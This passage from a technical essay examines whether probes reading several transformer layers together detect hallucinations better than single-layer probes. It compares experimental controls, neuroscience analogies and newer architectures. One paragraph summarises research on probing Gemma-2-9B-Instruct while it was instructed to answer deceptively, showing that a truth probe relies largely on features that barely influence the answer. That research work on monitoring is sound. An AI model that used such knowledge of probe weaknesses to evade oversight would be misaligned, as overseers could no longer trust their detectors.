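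The equivalent of the position control for a hallucination detector would be to give all answers on one topic the same random label. A joint probe that learned these labels much better than a single-layer probe might also rely on topic to detect hallucinations. Giving each answer its own random label is less useful, because a probe of any size should score 0.5 on labels that follow no rule. Lee and colleagues did this and obtained an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003, which is good evidence that no test data leaked into training.

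### Other checks on capacity

Another approach penalizes a probe for its complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A joint probe would do better than a single-layer probe on this measure only if its additional layers saved more bits on the labels than were needed to describe their weights.

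Nonlinear probes need particular care because they can compute a property that the model never computed. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) showed this in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* with a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks, each using two of the three numbers in the input. Linear probes could decode only the quantities relevant to the current task, but nonlinear probes reliably decoded both these and the irrelevant one.

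A network with random weights provides another baseline. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used one in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, which measured how well decoders could reconstruct the input to a layer of an image network from that layer's output. More powerful decoders often recovered more, but in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and random layers, the linear decoder and the largest decoder gave the same ranking.

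Running joint probes on an untrained copy of the model would also help show whether their gain over single-layer probes depends on training. Even an untrained transformer mixes its input differently at each layer, so a probe on all the layers has many random features to use. If the joint probe gains as much on the untrained copy as on the trained model, little of the gain comes from what the model learned.

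### Conditional probing

Conditional probing asks directly what one set of activations adds to another. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Conditional probing*, building on the definition of usable information. Call the baseline B and the state of interest h. They train one probe on B and h joined together, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

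Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

If performance is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, this difference estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The more common method trains separate probes on B and h and subtracts one score from the other. This penalises h for lacking information that B already supplies. Measured with separate probes, ELMo's first and second recurrent layers had 0.20 and 0.16 bits more information about parts of speech than the word embeddings did. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the second layer had lost very little that the embeddings could not provide. RoBERTa, an early transformer with 12 layers, showed the same pattern for parts of speech, but conditioning on the embeddings made no difference for sentiment or the names of people and places.

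To test for joint information, a researcher would set B to the best single layer and h to another layer, or to all the others. In the two-layer example, layer 1 alone has no information about the label, but it adds 0.99 bits when the probe also has layer 2. Probing each layer separately would not reveal this. Comparing a joint probe with its best input layer is already conditional probing, provided the researcher reports the cross-entropy loss.

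A positive result still doesn't show that a probe has to read the layers together. In the earlier example, where the label depends on two facts and each layer holds one, either layer alone provides 0.31 bits and adds 0.50 bits to the other, yet averaging the scores of single-layer probes is enough to predict the label.

Hewitt and colleagues prove that conditional usable information can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be. Both probes have the same shape, but the baseline probe receives zeros in place of the extra input, so only the other probe can overfit to that input. A negative estimate is therefore a sign of poor fitting.

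### Mixing the layers of BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) had already compared probes on growing sets of layers in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied BERT on eight tasks that ranged from parts of speech to coreference, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Their probe receives a blend of the states at all layers:

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

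The mixing weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. The researchers train s and γ together with the probe. Each layer adds only one learned number, so extra parameters can explain very little of any gain.

They also trained a series of probes that could use only the layers up to a certain depth. The differential score for layer l is the improvement that it brings:

Δₗ = Score(layers 0 to l) − Score(layers 0 to l − 1)

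In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement usually came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by sentence structure, the roles of words in an event, and coreference. Performance sometimes fell when the last one or two layers were added to the mix, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

A positive differential score shows only that adding a layer improves on the mix of the layers before it. The new layer might be better than all of them by itself, and then a single-layer probe would do just as well. The mixing weights are even harder to interpret. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that they depend only on the training data, so they don't indicate how important a layer is for new text.

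This method also can't detect some kinds of joint information. Because the mixing weights are positive, the probe can't subtract one layer from another. Writing the blend in terms of the updates makes the restriction clear. The update from layer k appears in every later state, so its weight in the blend is

sₖ + sₖ₊₁ + … + s_L

which can only shrink or stay the same as k increases. A later update never counts for more than an earlier one. In the two-layer example, the best possible blend is layer 2 alone, with an accuracy of 54%. A single attention step over layers has a similar limitation, though a probe with several attention heads can get around it by reading different layers with different heads.

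Tenney and colleagues' individual examples suggest where joint information might exist. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes of earlier layers classified Toronto as a place. Probes of later layers labelled it as the thing being "smoked", and then as an organisation, the sports team. The late layers contain the right classification, but may not show that an earlier layer had a different one. If such revisions were more common in false answers, comparing layers could help a detector.

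### The macaque controls applied to layers

Anthes and colleagues compared their recurrent decoder with several simpler or altered versions. Each comparison has a counterpart for the layers of a transformer, but some mean something different there.

The best time bin corresponds to the best single layer. The average response corresponds to the mean of the layers, which is less neutral than it sounds. The mean of the states h₀ to h_L is

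h₀ + Σₖ (L − k + 1)/(L + 1) · uₖ

where uₖ is the update from layer k. In a model with 32 layers, the first update has a weight of 32/33 and the last has a weight of 1/33. If a probe on this mean matches a joint probe, the layers don't need separate weights. If it does worse, that might only mean that the late updates matter.

The constant-input control gives the probe the same layer 32 times. This is a good test for a recurrent probe, which might benefit from extra steps of computation. For a linear probe with a ridge penalty, repeating the layer is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The 32 weight vectors affect the score only through their sum, v. The penalty is smallest when v is divided equally among the copies, which reduces it from λ‖v‖² to λ‖v‖²/32. A researcher who tunes the penalty properly would therefore see no change.

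The effect of shuffling layers also depends on the type of probe. Reordering the layers the same way for every text doesn't affect a linear probe on concatenated layers, because the probe can use the same weights for each layer in its new position. If the order is new for every text, there is no reason to treat the positions differently, so the best linear probe has the same weights at every position, which makes it a probe on the mean.

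A recurrent probe should be tested both with one scrambled layer order for every text and with a new order for each text. If the order is the same for every text, the probe can still learn which layer comes at each step, so a score close to the original would show that it doesn't depend on the layers' original sequence. Anthes and colleagues used a new order for each trial, which also removed information about which time bin each response came from. Using one scrambled order for all trials would have tested more specifically whether the order of the response matters, although an abrupt sequence may also be harder for a recurrent network to learn than a smooth one.

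The differences between successive layers are the updates, so a linear probe on all of them loses only what it could read from the token's original vector. As in the macaque study, giving the probe only the changes therefore doesn't separate movement from position. Subtracting before standardising is also important, because if each layer is rescaled first, the differences no longer equal the updates. Anthes and colleagues subtracted first to preserve the size of the changes at different times.

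### What the published comparisons leave open

Few studies have included enough of these controls to identify the cause of a gain. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a relatively strong comparison. Its detector is a small transformer that reads an early, a middle and a late layer, trained to be less confident the more the researchers disturb the input. It scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher than the best single layer. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from choosing a better layer, but it could still come from averaging or extra weights.

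The table sorts this and the earlier comparisons by which causes could still explain a gain:

| Comparison | Better layer | Averaging | More weights | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues: CLAP against the last layer | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bakker and Louizos: joined layers against one fixed layer | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bakker and Louizos: angles from all layers against one | Open | Open | Excluded | Open |
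| Hussain and Kantarcioglu: DRIFT against six single layers | Partly open | Open | Open | Open |
| Merzouk and colleagues: all layers against the best | Excluded | Open | Open | Open |
| Luan and colleagues: three layers against the best | Excluded | Open | Open | Open |
| Lee and colleagues: LayerMix against the best layer | Excluded | Open | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anthes and colleagues: full response against one time bin | Excluded | Open | Excluded | Open |

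In the macaque study, the equivalent of a better layer is a better time bin, and averaging includes adding up separate evidence from different bins. LayerMix is the only method whose gain has just one remaining explanation, which is averaging. None of the studies isolates information carried jointly by several layers, so the evidence that language models hold such information is still indirect.

### A decisive test

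An experiment that could settle the question would need little new technology. Testing Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B would allow direct comparison with Lee and colleagues' results, and testing a model with at least 70 billion parameters would show whether model size affects the results. Every probe should read the residual stream at the same token, so that the probes differ only in which layers they use.

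The tasks should leave single-layer probes room for improvement. Two tasks from Bakker and Louizos would be suitable. One is TruthfulQA with four options, where a probe on one layer scored 0.855. The other is predicting from the start of a maths solution whether the answer will be correct, where an ordinary single-layer probe scored 0.779. The third task should be detecting false statements in the model's own writing, since most practical detectors have to do this.

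A further task should contain joint information by design. The researchers could take saved states from two layers and find a direction in which both barely vary. For each example, they would draw a large random number, add it to both states along this direction, and then add the label to the later state. Nothing else in the states would reveal the random number, so a linear probe would need both layers to recover the label. A joint probe that couldn't find this planted signal would be no use for finding a natural one. Varying the signal's strength would show how weak a signal the probe could detect.

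All answers to the same question should stay together when the data are split. Test scores would come from an outer round of cross-validation, and the choice of layer and penalties from an inner round within the training data. Each type of probe should get the same number of tuning attempts.

The central comparison would be between the chosen layer, the averaged scores of several layers and a regularised linear probe on all of them. The joint probe should have two penalties, one for the chosen layer's weights and another for the rest:

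loss + λ₁‖w_best‖² + λ₂ Σ‖w_other‖²

As λ₂ increases, the probe turns into a single-layer probe, so it can match its best input, which Lee and colleagues' probe on three joined layers failed to do. The calculation is also manageable, because ridge regression can work from a table of similarities between the training texts, and the table for the joined layers is a weighted sum of the single-layer tables. With 5,000 texts, the joined table has 25 million entries, however many layers the probe reads.

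A recurrent probe like the macaque decoder would test for nonlinear relations between layers. It should run on the layers in their true order, on a fixed scrambled order, and on the chosen layer repeated as many times as the model has layers. The linear joint probe would also need the same-label shuffle and an untrained copy of each model.

The sizes of the training and test sets both affect the comparison. Training the probes on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 texts would show whether a gain fades as estimation error shrinks. An AUROC of 0.85 measured on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts has a standard error of about 0.009. Scoring both probes on the same texts cancels much of this error in the comparison, but detecting a difference of 0.002 would still require a much larger test set.

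These are the main patterns that could emerge:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The joint probe beats the last layer but not the chosen one | It had access to a better layer |
| Averaging several probes on the chosen layer gives the same gain | Averaging cancelled errors from limited training data |
| Averaging scores across layers matches the joint probe, and beats averaging on one layer | The layers hold separate evidence, and no probe has to read them together |
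| The gain is as large in an untrained model | The additional layers served as random features |
| The joint probe beats averaged scores, and the same-label shuffle removes its lead | The combination of layers contains information about the label |
| Only the recurrent probe gains, and repeating one layer doesn't help it | The relation between layers is probably nonlinear |
| The joint probe finds the planted signal but gains nothing on real tasks | One layer is enough for these labels and probes |

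A gain may have more than one cause. If the joint probe scored 0.03 higher than the probe on the chosen layer, and averaging scores accounted for 0.02 of that, only the remaining 0.01 could come from joint information.

The researchers should then test every probe on data from a new domain, without choosing the layer again. Bernardelle and colleagues' relevance task would suit this, because their probes worked less well on another language. If the joint probe beat the chosen single layer only on the new data, the researchers could use a small labelled sample from the new domain to pick a different layer. If that layer did as well as the joint probe, the advantage of reading every layer would be not having to know in advance which one will work.

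## Whether the network can use what a joint decoder finds

If a joint probe succeeds where every single-layer probe fails, the property can be decoded from the layers together, but the language model may not use it. Whether the model encodes the property depends on whether "encodes" means that a probe can decode the property or that the model uses it.

When Anthes and colleagues write that the ventral stream encodes information in its dynamics, they require only that a decoder can read it. Recordings alone are enough to test this claim, but the result depends on the decoder. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, so researchers have to fix the family of decoders in advance, as the definition of usable information does.

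On a stricter view, closer to the reasoning behind the snapshot, information counts only if the network's own later stages read it. DiCarlo and colleagues judge IT by weighted sums because a single neuron in the next area could compute one. This avoids attributing the decoder's computation to the network, but it requires knowing what the later stages can compute. Researchers can list every component of a transformer and its inputs, whereas in the brain they have to infer much of this from anatomy and experiments.

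### How a later brain area could read a time course

A brain area that receives signals from IT gets them continuously. If its neurons also excite and inhibit one another, some effect of the input at 80 milliseconds remains when the input at 120 milliseconds arrives. A simple linear model of such an area is

xₘ = W xₘ₋₁ + U uₘ

where uₘ is the input from IT in time bin m, xₘ is the area's own activity, U holds the strengths of the incoming connections and W those of the connections within the area. Substituting the equation into itself gives

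xₘ = U uₘ + W U uₘ₋₁ + W² U uₘ₋₂ + …

Activity from each time bin passes through W one more time than activity from the bin after it, so the area applies different weights to different moments. If W only made activity fade, the weights would differ in size but not in pattern, and the area would compute little more than a running average. Such an average barely helped in the macaque recordings. With richer connections, the area could approximate a linear decoder of the whole response.

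Anthes and colleagues argue that recurrent circuits downstream of IT can access the information in its dynamics. Their own decoder used only 64 recurrent units, so such a circuit needn't be large. But they trained those units on labelled categories and leave open whether any brain area has learned similar weights. Locust Kenyon cells show that a brain can also read a changing code one moment at a time.

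### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether this later area contributes to recognition by sending signals back to IT. The area receives input from IT and has strong connections back to it. They injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into about 0.4 cubic centimetres of the area in two monkeys. They recorded from 153 sites in IT on the same side of the brain and compared sessions with the drug to drug-free sessions on the previous day.

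In each trial, the monkey saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The researchers already knew each image's object solution time, the moment when a linear decoder of IT first matches the monkeys' accuracy. They compared 208 images solved between 90 and 120 milliseconds with 234 solved between 150 and 180, all of similar difficulty. The preprint, *Fast recurrent processing via ventral prefrontal cortex* (2020), gives these median changes under the drug:

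| Measure | Early-solved images | Late-solved images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of IT decoders at the solution time | +0.2% | −2.0% |
| Monkeys' performance | −4.8% | −7.4% |

Without the prefrontal signals, the average IT response didn't change significantly between 90 and 120 milliseconds, but it fell by about 32% between 150 and 180 milliseconds. AlexNet, which has no recurrent connections, explained 28% of the variance in the late response, up from 22%. IT's late activity therefore looked more like the output of a single forward sweep.

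The monkeys always received the drug on the second day, so a loss of motivation could have contributed. But low motivation should have affected both sides of the visual field. The drug was given to only one side of the brain, which mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field, and the extra deficit for late-solved images was larger when the object appeared on that side. In one monkey, the extra deficit was 3.3 points there and almost zero on the other side.

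Performance on early-solved images also fell by almost 5%, although decoding from IT at their solution times hardly changed. So some of the harm probably arose after IT, perhaps because the prefrontal cortex also helps the monkey choose an answer. Performance on late-solved images fell by 2.6 points more, and this difference is the selective effect.

This is causal evidence that late, recurrent activity matters for recognition, but it doesn't show that any area reads the trajectory. Each IT decoder used a single time bin, and the drug made decoding from those bins less accurate. The results would be the same if the prefrontal cortex helped IT reach a better final pattern and a later area read only that pattern. Kar and DiCarlo also note that they did not identify the exact route the signals take back.

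Testing whether any brain area uses the trajectory of IT's activity would require changing the early activity while keeping the late activity the same. If the monkey's choices changed, some area must have used the early activity in a way that the late activity didn't capture. This would be difficult because early activity helps produce late activity, so an experimenter would have to control both.

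### What each part of a transformer can read

In a transformer, the wiring answers much of the question. These are the inputs of each standard component:

| Component | From the current token | From earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head at layer l | The stream entering layer l | Their streams entering layer l |
| MLP at layer l | The stream after layer l's attention | Nothing |
| Output step | The final stream | Nothing |

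No component of the network receives two layers' states of the same token as separate inputs. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes this limit. Each layer gets one compressed state that mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the layer can't choose among them.

In the two-layer example, a joint probe recovered the label y by subtracting layer 1's n from layer 2's n + y. Layer 3 receives only n + y, so it cannot subtract n. If the stream also held n in another direction, layer 3 could subtract it, but so could a linear probe on layer 2 alone.

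If a token's later layers can combine two earlier states, the information they need must still be in the residual stream, where a single-layer probe may find it. The probe may need to be nonlinear because the layers themselves are nonlinear.

The model can get around this limit at later tokens. A head at layer 2 can copy n from an earlier token, and a head at layer 3 can copy n + y from the same token. If the two heads write to different directions, the later token's stream contains both numbers and its MLP can compare them. A joint probe on the earlier token would then have found information that the model uses. A single-layer probe on the later token could find it too, so researchers whose joint probes outperform single-layer ones should also probe the tokens that follow.

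When the model writes text, information can also pass from late layers back to early ones through the token it chooses, which becomes the next input. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each choice can carry at most 17 bits, far less than a vector of 4,096 numbers can.

### Architectures that let layers read earlier ones

Some newer models remove the limit. In Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues' *DenseFormer* (2024), each block (one attention step and one MLP) receives a weighted sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier blocks:

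Yᵢ = αᵢ₀X₀ + αᵢ₁X₁ + … + αᵢᵢXᵢ

Here Xⱼ is the output of block j and Yᵢ is the input to the next block. Training sets the weights α, which are then the same for every text. The weights can be negative, so a block could receive the difference between two states. In the two-layer example, layer 3 could receive y directly. It would still get only one weighted sum, and the model would have to learn the right weights during training.

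*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) changes the attention heads so that each learns its own mix of the keys and values from all earlier layers. One head can therefore read a token's early state while another reads its late state, which comes close to giving a layer two separate inputs.

*Hyper-Connections* (2024), from ByteDance, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a series of large models that use a later version, one step is

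Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

The rows of X are the streams. A blends them into one vector for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model can keep early content in one stream while it overwrites another, but each layer still receives a single vector. *mHC* (2025) introduced the later version, which restricts B so that signals don't grow out of control in deep models. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large models use a simpler variant that does not mix the streams through B.

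Attention residuals go further, because the weights depend on the text. The input to layer l is

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

where v₀ is the original token vector and each other vᵢ is what layer i added. A standard transformer gives all of these a weight of 1. Here, a softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of 1, so a layer can't subtract one output from another. It doesn't need to in the two-layer example, since the updates are available separately and layer 2's update is y itself.

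Storing every update takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team adds up the updates within blocks of layers, and later layers select from the block totals. Using about eight blocks kept most of the benefit. Later layers cannot distinguish updates within the same finished block, so this version separates distant layers better than neighbouring ones. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) extends the original design by running several independent softmaxes over the earlier outputs, without adding parameters.

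All four designs improved language modelling in their developers' tests:

| Design | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Pagliardini and colleagues: weighted sums of earlier blocks | 48 blocks reached a perplexity of 17.84, compared with 17.94 for a standard model with 64 |
| *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*: heads that read all earlier layers | 64 layers matched a standard model with 128 |
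| *mHC*: several streams, 27 billion parameters | Final loss was 0.021 lower, and the average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 57.6 |
| *Attention Residuals*: choice among blocks | Matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried a standard model with an adjustable weight on each skip connection, which carries the stream past a layer. The weights helped very little, so direct access to earlier blocks seems to matter more than rescaling the stream.

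Attention residuals may lower the loss partly by making training easier. In the Kimi Team's large test model, they kept the layers' outputs from growing with depth and spread the training signal more evenly. Models with attention residuals also learn different representations, since their early layers can store content for later ones to retrieve. The lower loss therefore doesn't prove that standard models contain valuable information that their own layers can't reach.

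In a standard transformer, the streams of all tokens at one layer determine everything that follows. This is not true with attention residuals, because a later layer can retrieve an update that had almost no weight in the input to an earlier one. The case for joint probes is therefore stronger in these models. Other developers have begun to adopt the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses the block version and sums the updates of four transformer layers in each block.

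### Removing what a probe reads

A network's wiring shows which information a layer could use, but finding out whether the layer uses it requires an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the information a probe has identified and measures how much the model's performance drops. The 2021 paper that introduced the method found that a property can be easy to decode and still matter little for the task.

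*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on are also the ones that affect the model's answer. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and trained a probe for truth on layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activity into 16,384 features, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

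They then subtracted groups of features from the activity and let the model continue. Removing features that ranked high in both rankings reversed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did, so the probe depended heavily on content that had little influence on the answer.

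The contrast was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then reversed 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features reversed 8.5%. So the probe-only features did have some effect, but the size of a probe's weights predicted it poorly.

The form of the intervention also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas could predict with an average AUROC of 0.84 whether a transplanted reasoning state would lead Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer. Turning the model's state towards the average direction for a task left accuracy at 46%, but using a separate direction for each question raised it to 85%. Anyone who tested only the average direction would have concluded that the directions had no effect. But the separate directions came from states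 that had already produced the right answer to the same question, so they may have contained that answer.

### A causal test across layers

A joint probe's finding needs an intervention that changes the combination of two layers without changing what either reveals alone. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, carried out a related test on a model with four parallel residual streams and 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappeared:

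recovery = 1 − (damage with one stream missing) / (damage with both missing)

Average recovery ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the pair. If the model relied on a combination of the two streams, one would expect cases in which both together were enough but neither was enough alone. No such cases were found. The model was small and had learned few facts, so larger models may behave differently.

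In a standard transformer, the equivalent test has to work through later tokens. The experimenter could replace one token's state at layer 10 with a state from another text, let the following tokens read it, and restore the original state at layer 11. She could then make or omit a second replacement at layer 20. If M is the model's preference for one answer, the joint effect is

J = M₁₀,₂₀ − M₁₀ − M₂₀ + M₀

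where the subscripts show which layers she replaced, and M₀ is the preference with no replacement. If the two changes simply add up, J is zero.

The replacement states should change the joint probe's reading but not that of any single-layer probe. J can also be nonzero simply because the network is nonlinear, so the experimenter needs control pairs that disturb the activity equally without changing the joint reading. The model should give well-formed answers throughout.

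If J is zero, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one direction from either the early or the late layers of Emu3, a model of text and images, harmed almost the same tasks. The researchers suggest that Emu3 stores redundant spatial information in both sets of layers. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test on other layers and tokens before concluding that the model does not use the combination.

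With attention residuals, the experimenter can run the test within one token. They can change the stored output of an early block just as a later layer reads it, leave the other blocks alone, and see whether the answer changes.
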